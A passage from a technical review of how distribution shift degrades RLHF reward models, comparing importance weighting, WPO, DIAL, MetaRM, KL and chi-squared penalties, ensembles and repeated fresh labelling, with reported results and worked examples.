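5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset PPO's optimizer and its value network, which estimates the expected reward.
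6. Train the policy on another 100,000 responses, and repeat from step 3 if desired.

The KL reference moves to the current policy because the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy, and the penalty should keep the policy there. A two-round run retrains the reward model once, and a three-round run retrains it twice. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

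To keep the variance down, they replace the full pair weight w with

[w / (α + (1 − α)w)]^η.

The exponent η pulls all the weights towards 1. The parameter α makes the weight "relative" by comparing π with a mixture of π and π1, which caps the ratio at 1/(1 − α). Both changes reduce variance but add some bias. All the main language-model experiments use η = 0.001 and α = 0.9.

Ackermann and colleagues first tested importance weighting, without flattening, on a single-prompt task where each response is a point in a two-dimensional square. The true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, so it can't represent that reward. With ordinary PPO, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current choices fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. After weighted retraining, the reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the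 policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. This is the clearest evidence that the weights themselves can help, but it comes from a small, badly misspecified model on a task where the initial policy covers much of the space.

The language-model experiments used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold reward model, both to label the pairs and to judge the results. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests from the Alpaca-Farm dataset. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

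| Task and model | Initial policy | DPO | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
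| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

(DPO is direct preference optimization. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the PPO column and the new method both use a related algorithm, GRPO.)

Three rounds beat PPO in all six settings, by 3 to 28 points. The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three rounds. The remaining rows each use one seed. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B probably reflects a poor PPO run, since PPO did worse there than on the smaller Pythia model.

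To check whether the result depended on the gold model, Ackermann and colleagues also trained and evaluated Pythia 1B with judgements from GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model. The win rate was 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% for two rounds and 70.4% for three, again with one seed.

### Did the weights produce the gains?

With η = 0.001 the weights are almost equal, which removes the variance problem but also nearly all of the correction. If α = 1, a pair whose log ratio is 80 gets a weight of 1.08 instead of its full weight of about 10³⁴. With α = 0.9 the ratio can't exceed 10, so the final weight can't exceed about 1.002. Pairs that have become less likely get somewhat lower weights, for example 0.92 at a log ratio of −80. If all the log ratios lie between −80 and 80, the effective sample size is at least 99.8% of the data.

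For the ideal tilted policy, the ratio π/π1 is proportional to exp(r̂/β), so raising it to the power η gives weights proportional to exp(ηr̂/β). Leaving α aside, these flattened weights correspond to a policy trained with a penalty of β/η instead of β. For the Pythia 1B runs, where β = 0.05, that penalty would be 50. In the four-response example at β = 0.25, type C makes up 78% of the policy's responses and 2.00% of the training responses. Flattened weighting would raise its share of the training data to 2.01%.

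Ackermann and colleagues used an exponent of 0.001, which they suggest is roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, since their chatbot responses have 106 tokens. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, and one over both responses in a pair requires about 0.005. Their exponent is several times smaller than either, so it flattens the ratios more.

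Their ablation on summarization with Pythia 1B, with one seed per row, tests two other parts of the method:

| | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with moved KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with two rounds, and for about two thirds of the 12.1 points gained with three. That change keeps the original reward model and uses no weights. The full method adds another 1.1 or 4.2 points. Given that PPO's win rate varied by 2.7 points across seeds in the main experiment, 1.1 points could easily be chance, and 4.2 points in one run is suggestive at best. (The comparison is rough, because those seeds also changed the initial policy and the labels.)

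Even if the remaining gain is real, it may come from retraining and not from the weights. Suppose the first reward model is r̂1 and the second r̂2. When the KL reference moves after the first round, the ideal policy after the second round is proportional to

π1 · exp(r̂1/β) · exp(r̂2/β) = π1 · exp((r̂1 + r̂2)/β).

This is the policy one would get by averaging the two reward models and halving β. Two reward models trained on the same labels usually make somewhat different errors, for instance because they saw the data in a different order, and averaging would cancel some of them. Ackermann and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles of reward models improved alignment. So retraining could help even if every weight were 1.

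The obvious control is to repeat the whole procedure but retrain the reward model with equal weights, by setting η to 0. None of the reported comparisons does this, but one varies η on a variant of Pythia 1B with two rounds. With α = 1, the win rates were 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At η = 0.03, the weights differ substantially (a log ratio of 80 gives a weight of 11), yet the win rate is no higher than at 0.001. With one run per setting this is weak evidence, but it fits the view that something other than the weights produces most of the gain.

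Ackermann and colleagues make a reasonable case that the method as a whole works. It beat PPO at every value of η they tested and on every smaller dataset they tried, though DPO did better when labels were scarce. More rounds kept helping, up to 74.9% with five. They also considered whether moving the reference simply weakens the KL penalty. For a fixed reward model, the formula above implies that moving the reference once has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. They therefore ran PPO with β between 0.05 and 0.001. A lower β helped, but no setting matched the three-round method on gold score or on the trade-off between gold score and divergence.

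Given that comparison, a weaker penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights, because those PPO runs didn't retrain the reward model or move the reference.

Their test of retraining frequency is also hard to interpret. Retraining after every 100,000 samples gave better final results than retraining after 50,000, 25,000 or 10,000, even though more frequent retraining should keep the reward model closer to the policy if the weights correct the shift. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value network is responsible, because it is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset. That explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment can't separate the benefit of fresher weights from the harm of more resets.

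### Weighted Preference Optimization

A related method applies weights to DPO instead of to a reward model. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, weight each pair by the current policy's probability of writing both responses:

w = π(a_w|s) · π(a_l|s).

This weighting uses the numerator of the importance weight but not the denominator. The derivation starts from a hypothetical procedure that samples new pairs from the current policy π and keeps only those already in the labelled dataset. Each distinct pair in the dataset would then appear in proportion to its probability under π.

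Dropping the denominator is a problem because π1 determined which pairs entered the dataset. Suppose responses come in two styles with equally many possible wordings. π1 writes the first style 90% of the time, and the current policy writes both equally often. The correct weights for single responses are 0.56 and 5, which restore an even mix. Without the denominator, both styles get the same weight and the mix stays at 90 to 10. Ackermann and colleagues show that the simplified weight is a correct importance weight only if π1 gives every response the same probability.

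Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues have a practical reason for leaving out the denominator. The responses in their roughly 63,000 pairs come from a variety of other models, including GPT-4, so there is no single known π1. They also replace the probability of the whole response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the full product would be tiny and highly variable. By default, they then adjust for the model's confidence at each token so that responses typical of the current policy get weights near 1.

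With five seeds per setting, the method raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4%, and Llama 3 8B's from 28.2% to 33.8%. The two methods were nearly equal on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the weighted version beat plain DPO in three of the six settings and did worse in the other three. So giving more weight to pairs that resemble the current policy's output can help on some tasks, but these results don't show how well true importance weights would work.

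*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the denominator. It weights each whole example response by the product of its token ratios during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, and reports strong performance. That setting has no reward model and only one response per example, so the weight has one policy ratio instead of two.

### Large networks can stop responding to weights

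Even accurate weights with low variance may do little in a large network. Weights set how heavily the loss penalizes each error, so they matter when a model has to make errors on some training examples. A network large enough to fit every training label does not have to trade one error against another.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. Flipping 5% of the labels made little difference, since the network could fit the flipped labels too. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. Removing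 examples of one class from the training set had a lasting effect.

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering a logistic loss by scaling up the scores, and the examples closest to the decision boundary come to dominate the loss. In a linear model, the boundary then approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple argument for why weights can't change this. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the example three times, and duplicates don't move the widest-margin boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of how the weights' effect fades during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai,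 Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the negative result to methods that change the weights during training, and finds that a small amount of regularization doesn't help.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss function, not the size of the network. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially as an example's margin grows, so a fixed weight soon becomes irrelevant. With a loss that shrinks only polynomially, the final boundary depends on the weights, and in their image experiments this improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. The effect can still be much weaker than the nominal weight. According to *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023), weighting some examples by Q under a polynomial loss of degree m is like multiplying their labels by Q^(1/(m+2)), which is only 4.6 for Q = 100 and m = 1. In Wang and colleagues' theory,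 good results require weights close to the cube of the usual ones, whereas Ackermann and colleagues had to shrink their weights to control the variance.

The Bradley–Terry loss is a logistic loss on the difference between two scores, so the theory is relevant to a reward model that ranks every training pair correctly. Disagreement among raters wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because most pairs appear only once and a large enough model can fit each label. But training usually stops much earlier. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle, while people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarizes theory in which weights still affect generalization when training is short. Fading is therefore probably a minor problem for reward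 models trained for a few passes, and variance the larger one.

Some theory is also more favourable to weighting. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) proves that well-chosen weights can tighten the error bound by a constant factor in selected regions of the input space. This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues, who study where training ends up rather than how tight the bound is. But a constant-factor improvement is small next to the exponential penalty of weighting whole responses.

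### Weighting only what matters for the label

The theory in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* shows another potential problem with weighting by comparing weights based on observed rewards with weights based on an imperfect learned reward. RLHF produces the second kind because its exponential tilt depends on r̂. If the learned reward peaks in a narrow region, the weights concentrate there, which amplifies both approximation and sampling error in the bound on the policy's shortfall. The penalty β then can't be lowered as far before the bound becomes useless. These are upper bounds for a simplified model with Gaussian inputs, so they identify a possible mechanism but don't measure its size in language models.

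Jiao and colleagues try to reduce the variance by ignoring changes that don't affect the label. Their method learns a short representation of the input that predicts the label, estimates the ratio of new to old probabilities for that representation, and trains a weighted classifier on it. In the example of the 100 word choices, if only the first word affects quality, the weight depends on that word alone and is either 1.4 or 0.6. The effective sample size is then 86% of the data instead of one part in 2.8 million.

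Computing importance weights from a representation that leaves out features irrelevant to the label could matter a great deal for reward models, since much of what changes during policy optimization may be wording that raters don't care about. Jiao and colleagues' method had the highest average accuracy among four variants across six synthetic and real datasets, but those were classification tasks with no policy trained against the model. The method also depends on the representation keeping everything that affects the label. If the representation keeps tone but loses correctness, confident right and confident wrong answers get the same weight, and the omitted-variable problem returns.

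## What do the other corrections assume?

Importance weighting reuses old labels but adds no information about responses that the initial policy rarely produced. Some other methods try to get it from the current policy's unlabelled responses. Penalties and cautious scoring keep the policy close to the responses that people have judged, and repeated labelling collects new judgements.

### Making old and new responses look alike

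Developers can sample as many responses from the current policy as their compute allows, but labels are scarce. Domain adaptation tries to apply what a model learned from labelled "source" data to unlabelled "target" data. For a reward model, the source is π1's labelled responses and the target is π's unlabelled ones.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, apply this idea in a method called DIAL. A language model turns each prompt and response into a representation. One output layer, the reward head, computes the score from it, and another, the critic, tries to tell source from target. Training repeats three steps:

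1. Train the critic to give source responses higher numbers than target responses, while limiting how steeply its output can change. The gap between the two averages then estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the source representations to turn them into the target ones.
2. Adjust the language model to shrink that gap.
3. Adjust the language model and the reward head to fit the labelled source pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

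The representation is meant to keep the features that make a response good and drop those that only mark it as old or new. Wu and Choudhury tested this on four kinds of transfer with a 2-billion-parameter model. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows rank correlation with human scores.

| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
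| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| 10 labelled safety examples → full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Essay fragments → whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did about as well as using target labels when the target was a translation of the source. The same answers are good in both languages and equally common, so the two sets differ only in language. Whole essays differ from fragments in more than surface form, and DIAL closed only a seventh of the gap in that case.

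Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL during policy optimization. They trained a small chat model with PPO on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse, such as a harmless question about how to "kill" a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, they sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to those responses. Across three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The result is encouraging, but the task is small and its true reward depends only on whether the model complied or refused.

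### The error term that needs labels

Shai Ben-David and colleagues' classical theory of domain adaptation shows what this approach assumes. For a classifier h, let ε_S(h) be its error rate on the source and ε_T(h) its error rate on the target. Let h* be the classifier that minimizes the sum of these two error rates, and let λ be that minimum. Let d be the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often a pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target.

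Whenever h is wrong about a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate is at most d more than their disagreement rate on the source, which in turn is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ.

A developer can measure the first term on old labels and estimate the second from unlabelled responses. Estimating the joint error λ requires target labels, because λ includes an error rate on the target. λ is large when no single classifier is accurate on both sets. Alignment can make it larger, because it reduces d by discarding differences between old and new responses, some of which may concern quality.

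Policy optimization makes this likely, since its purpose is to change how many responses are good. If the two sets of representations match exactly, any classifier that uses them accepts the same share of old and new responses. In the earlier GSM8K experiment, the share of successful answers rose from 30.2% to 64.7%. A classifier on perfectly aligned representations would then have error rates on the two sets that add up to at least 34.5 percentage points. If it was wrong about 5% of the old answers, it would be wrong about at least 29.5% of the new ones. The average reward would also be the same before and after training, however much the policy had improved. DIAL therefore works best when the frequency of good responses stays about the same. (Its alignment is only partial in practice, which softens the problem.)

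Wu and Choudhury's own theorem has no joint-error term. For a reward model whose score changes by at most K per unit of distance, they bound the target error by the source error plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance. The proof averages over the other response in each pair and uses the same averaged function for source and target. That step can fail if different responses win in the source and target sets.

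For example, suppose each response is described by a single number. The higher number wins in the source pair, 0 and 1, but the lower number wins in the target pair, 0.01 and 1.01. The Wasserstein distance between the source and target responses is only 0.01. A reward model that multiplies the number by 5 has a source error of 0.7%, so the theorem limits the target error to about 3%, but it is actually 99.3%. Measuring the distance between ordered pairs of winners and losers would make the bound hold, but this again requires target labels.

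Wu and Choudhury list a similar failure among the method's limitations. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out. The source lists contain fruit with one vegetable, and the target lists contain vegetables with one fruit. The model could align fruit with vegetables and learn to pick whatever is not fruit, which is right on the source and wrong on the target. They suggest using more varied target data to address this. However, when they ran the task with 20 pairings of food categories, DIAL raised average accuracy from 32% to 56%, where guessing gives 20%.

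### Spreading out the scores

Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, start from a different symptom. After PPO, their reward model gave nearly equal scores to different responses to the same prompt. Their method, MetaRM, tries to restore the differences without new labels:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
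2. Take a trial step in the reward model's parameters that increases the average of σ(|r̂(s, a_i) − r̂(s, a_j)|) over pairs of these responses.
3. At the trial parameters, compute the gradient of the usual loss on the old labelled pairs.
4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters, and repeat.

To a first approximation, this favours ways of fitting the old labels that also spread out the scores on new responses. The developer then runs PPO against the adapted reward model and starts another round.

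Dou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way and used 100 prompts per task to compare it with the same model before RLHF. GPT-4 preferred the trained model on helpfulness in 39% of comparisons after one round, 62% after two, 73% after three and 67% after four, and many of the rest were ties. On summaries, it preferred the trained model in 51% after one round, 78% after four and 72% after five. Against a model trained with ordinary PPO, the model from the best round won 65% of comparisons and lost 5% on helpfulness, and won 62% and lost 31% on summaries. A six-point drop on 100 prompts could be chance, but win rates fell after the best round on all three tasks with both GPT-4 and human judges.

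MetaRM's spreading objective uses the absolute difference between scores, so reversing the ranking of the new responses would satisfy it equally well. Which response should score higher has to come from the old labels, so MetaRM assumes that whatever separated good from bad among π1's responses still does so among π's. In the four-response example, 94% of π1's confident answers are good, so the old data mostly associate confidence with quality. Spreading the scores further in that direction would overrate confident wrong answers even more.

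Scores may also bunch together because training has made the policy's responses equally good, in which case a correct reward model should give them similar scores. Dou and colleagues measured the adapted model's accuracy only on held-out pairs from the original preference data, where it matched that of a model trained the ordinary way. The higher win rates are evidence that the new scores were often useful, but they don't measure how often the reward model ranked the current policy's responses correctly.

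### Labels from the policy's own majority

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, create artificial preference labels. They sample ten responses to each instruction from a policy already trained with RLHF and group those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half the responses, they label its highest-scoring member "preferred" and a random response from another group "rejected". They then add these pairs to the human preferences, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again from its starting point.

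With a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%, as judged by simulated annotators. With human preferences and human evaluators, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. The gains are modest, as one might expect when the artificial preferences agreed with the simulated annotator 59% of the time. The policy's own judgments agreed 52% of the time, and the old reward model's 56%.

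The method treats the most common answer as the best one. This often works for questions with one right answer but helps little with open-ended ones. The filter rejected a request to describe the reign of King Charles II, where only 10% of the answers agreed, and accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious", where 70% did. Preferred responses were also longer on average (510 characters against 449), so the new labels could strengthen a bias towards length.

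Overoptimization can make the majority rule label wrong answers as preferred, so the rule is least reliable when the reward model most needs repair. In the four-response example, confident right answers make up 56% of the policy's output at β = 0.5, so the rule would label them as preferred. At β = 0.25, confident wrong answers make up 78%, so the artificial labels would favour them over right ones.

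Lang and colleagues also tested a variant without artificial labels, which reached 49.1% and 56.5% on the same two measures. It trains the representation to keep what two responses to the same prompt have in common and to discard the rest as superficial. This may also discard differences in quality, which a reward model has to detect. The loss on human-labelled pairs counteracts this, but only for differences that those pairs contain.

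All three methods learn only from the current policy's unlabelled responses and the old judgements, so none of them can detect a change in the raters' standard.

### Bounding the error by limiting the shift

A developer can instead leave the reward model alone and keep the policy where its scores are reliable. The coverage bound introduced earlier makes this precise, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* derives it in a few steps. Let e = r̂ − r* be the reward model's error on a response, and let w be the importance weight, here including the prompt. The gap between a policy's average score and its average true reward is the average error on its responses, which one can rewrite as a weighted average over the training distribution:

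E_π[e] = E_train[w · e].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product:

|E_train[w · e]| ≤ √E_train[w²] · √E_train[e²].

As noted earlier, E_train[w²] equals one plus the χ²-divergence, so

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √E_train[e²].

This is the earlier bound, with the coverage coefficient C written as √(1 + χ²). The two sides are equal when the error is proportional to the weight, that is, when the policy favours each response in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it. Policy optimization moves the policy roughly toward this case, so the worst case is relevant in practice.

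The weight is the product of a prompt ratio and a policy ratio, and the coefficient splits in the same way:

C ≤ C_prompt · C_policy.

C_prompt is the root-mean-square ratio of new to old prompt frequencies. C_policy is the root-mean-square ratio of π to π1 on the worst prompt. Using the worst prompt can make the product much larger than C. Suppose the labelled data contain two prompts equally often, but policy training uses the first prompt 80% of the time. C_prompt is 1.17. If the root-mean-square ratio of π to π1 is 1.2 on the first prompt and 5.5 on the second, the product is 6.4, but C is only about 2.1 because the second prompt is used just 20% of the time in policy training.

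The bound assumes the target reward for each response stays fixed, so it applies to covariate shift. It also requires the mean squared error against r*, which developers generally can't measure from pairwise labels.

### What a KL penalty leaves open

The bound depends on χ², while the usual penalty limits KL. KL is never larger than χ², but a small KL divergence can accompany an enormous χ². Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a policy that gives one particular response a fraction α of the time and otherwise behaves like π1. If π1 gives that response with a much smaller probability q, then

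KL ≈ α · log(α/q), while χ² = α² · (1/q − 1).

The first expression grows with the logarithm of 1/q and the second in proportion to 1/q. With α = 1% and q = 10⁻¹², the KL divergence is about 0.2 nats but C is about 10,000. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the training distribution could then overstate the policy's average reward by 100, if it overrated that one response by 10,000 points and made no other errors.

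If scores can only lie between 0 and 1, a response that appears 1% of the time can distort the average by no more than 0.01. So the danger from such a rare response depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under π1, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from π1 arbitrarily close to zero. To raise the average by at least about c, such a policy produces responses scoring above a very high threshold t about c/t of the time. As t rises, these responses become less frequent and the KL divergence approaches zero. When only the errors are heavy-tailed, the true reward stays near that of π1.

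A KL penalty works well if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in that case, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if true quality is also light-tailed and is unbounded.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models, Starling 7B, scored unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but its log-probability was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. This suggests that a KL penalty blocks such nonsense strings. But their positive result assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they don't expect to hold in practice.

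### Penalizing χ² instead

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalizing χ² directly. If the objective is the average score minus (β/2) · χ², the best policy has the form

π(a|s) = π1(a|s) · max(0, (r̂(s, a) − c)/β),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now grows linearly with its score, where a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. The four-response example shows how much this can matter at nearly the same average score:

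| | Initial policy | KL penalty, β = 0.5 | χ² penalty, β = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident, right (score 1) | 0.300 | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| B: plain, wrong (score 0) | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0 |
| C: confident, wrong (score 2) | 0.020 | 0.274 | 0.118 |
| D: plain, right (score 0) | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.34 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Share of good responses | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.882 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
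| Coverage coefficient | 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The χ² policy has moved further in KL but has better coverage, because it gains most of its score from a common response and less from a rare one. Its 88% is also the highest this penalty reaches at any β, whereas the KL penalty peaks at 59%. However, the reward model's ranking hasn't changed, so C still gets the largest boost, and at β = 0.02 the χ² policy produces only C.

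A χ² penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, as it does here for B and D. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL term, which keeps every probability positive and lets them implement the method by changing one line of DPO. If true rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

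They interpret this as pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. They prove that the learned policy's shortfall against any comparison policy depends on how well the data cover that comparison policy. With enough labels, the χ² method therefore performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, though it may miss a better policy that the data cover poorly. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on coverage of every policy it might learn, including very bad ones.

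The guarantee assumes no misspecification, meaning that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy class contains the ideal policy. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for general preferences, which can be cyclic (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). The best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

Another way to be pessimistic is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If the scores for an unfamiliar response differ widely, the policy gains little from writing it. Averaging the scores is a milder version. Both methods depend on the models making different errors. When none of the training pairs includes a confident wrong answer, every model may learn to reward confidence, and even the lowest score for such an answer will be too high.

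Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested both versions on reward models from successive rounds of training. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the average and the minimum improved substantially and came close to the best method in the study, training one model on all the labels. Both versions require running every reward model on every response during policy optimization.

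### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

The most direct correction is to have people judge the current policy's responses. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues described an online version of RLHF in which they kept collecting labels during policy training and periodically retrained the reward model.

Even a moderate share of fresh labels limits the coverage coefficient. If a fraction m of the labelled responses comes from the current policy, no weight can exceed 1/m, and C can't exceed 1/√m. With half the labels from π and half from π1, C is at most 1.41, no matter how far the policy has moved. Labelling fresh responses also reveals the relevant errors quickly. In the four-response example, ten responses from the policy at β = 0.25 almost certainly contain several confident wrong answers.

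Wolf and colleagues studied how to organize repeated rounds. In each of four rounds, they used the latest policy to sample pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, labelled the pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained a small reward model, and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. They ran most settings with eight seeds.

The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive. Some overoptimization remained in every setting, and the two reward distributions still drifted apart late in each round, as expected when the policy moves away from the latest labels.

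Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best. An equal-sized sample across rounds, or only the newest labels, did worse but still far better than a single round. The result for the newest labels is the most informative about distribution shift. That reward model had as many labels in round four as in round one, so its improvement came from where the labels were collected, not how many there were. The advantage of keeping everything is harder to interpret, because by round four it also meant four times as much data. Wolf and colleagues don't report a run with 4,000 labels from the initial policy, so the two effects can't be separated.

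The best results came from restarting the policy from its initial version each round. The reward model then had to score early responses as well as late ones, which is a good reason to keep old labels in this setup. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the last two rounds. Starting each round partway between the earlier starting point and the trained policy gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

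Training on all the labels makes each round use more compute than the last. Over four rounds, the reward models process ten batches of labels, compared with four if each uses only the newest batch. With human judges, the labelling would probably cost more than the training. Lang and colleagues add that repeated collection complicates the whole system, and that keeping data quality high over a long period takes significant work.

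Of these corrections, only fresh labels can address all three types of shift. Each new labelled example is drawn from the current P(s) π(a|s) P(y|s, a), so none of these factors has to match its earlier value. The responses come from the current policy, good and bad labels occur at their current frequencies, and the judgements follow the raters' current standard.

This holds for the new labels alone. Mixing in old labels is sound under covariate shift, but it dilutes the correction if the raters' standard has changed. If 70% of raters used to approve a type of answer and 40% do now, a dataset with 3,000 old labels for it and 1,000 new ones gives an approval rate of 62.5%. Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep all the labels comes from experiments with a fixed gold reward model, where the standard could not change.

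Fresh labels also help only if they reflect what the developer wants. If raters are as easy to mislead as those in Wen and colleagues' experiments, repeating the same labelling would not fix the reward model, but more time, better tools or more expert raters might.

### The corrections compared

| Correction | What must stay fixed | Data it needs | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting of labelled pairs | How raters judge any given response | Old labels; each response's probability under both policies | Errors on responses missing from the old data |
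| Weighting by the current policy's probability alone | How raters judge any given response | Old labels; current policy's probabilities | Skew in what the initial policy wrote |
| Weighting on a short representation | The link between representation and label | Old labels; unlabelled new responses | Differences in quality that the representation loses |
| Prior-shift update | The mix of responses within each label | New label frequencies, or unlabelled responses plus a reliable classifier | Wrong rankings within a prompt |
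| Re-estimating subclass frequencies | The mix of responses within each subclass | Old labels; unlabelled new responses | Overrated responses that score the same as good ones |
| Reweighting by rater group | Each group's standard | Old labels that record the group; new group sizes | Changes within a group |
| Correction for a known effect of predictions | The formula linking old and new labels | Old labels; the formula's constants | Changes of unknown form or size |
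| Giving old labels less weight | The standard, over short periods | A steady supply of dated labels | Sudden changes before new labels arrive |
| Allowance for omitted variables | Their influence, within an assumed limit | Old labels; unlabelled new responses | Influence beyond that limit |
| DIAL | Roughly, the share of good responses and what marks them as good | Old labels; unlabelled new responses | Good and bad responses that it aligns wrongly |
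| MetaRM | The features that separate good from bad | Old labels; several new responses per prompt | Scores that differ in the wrong direction |
| Reward learning on policy, with artificial labels | The link between common answers and good ones | Old labels; many new responses per prompt | Errors that the policy makes most of the time |
| KL penalty | How raters judge any given response | The reference policy's probabilities | Extreme overrating of rare responses |
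| χ² penalty | How raters judge any given response | The reference policy's probabilities | The reward model's wrong rankings |
| Ensembles and worst-case scores | How raters judge any given response | Old labels; several reward models | Errors that all the models share |
| Fresh labels in repeated rounds | Nothing up to the time of labelling; then the standard, until the next round | New judgements of the current policy's responses | Judgements that miss the intended target |

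## What do measurements show about the dominant shift?

To find out which type of shift made a reward model less accurate, researchers have to hold some of the factors P(s), π(a|s) and P(y|s, a) fixed while the others change.

### Tests that separate the types

Researchers can test for concept shift by having the same raters judge the initial policy's responses again after training, shuffled with the new policy's responses so that the raters can't tell which are which. Suppose the raters approve 70% of the old responses the first time, 64% the second time, and 50% of the new ones. Of the 20-point drop, 6 points are due to a change in the raters' standard (or their mood that day), and the other 14 are due to the new responses.

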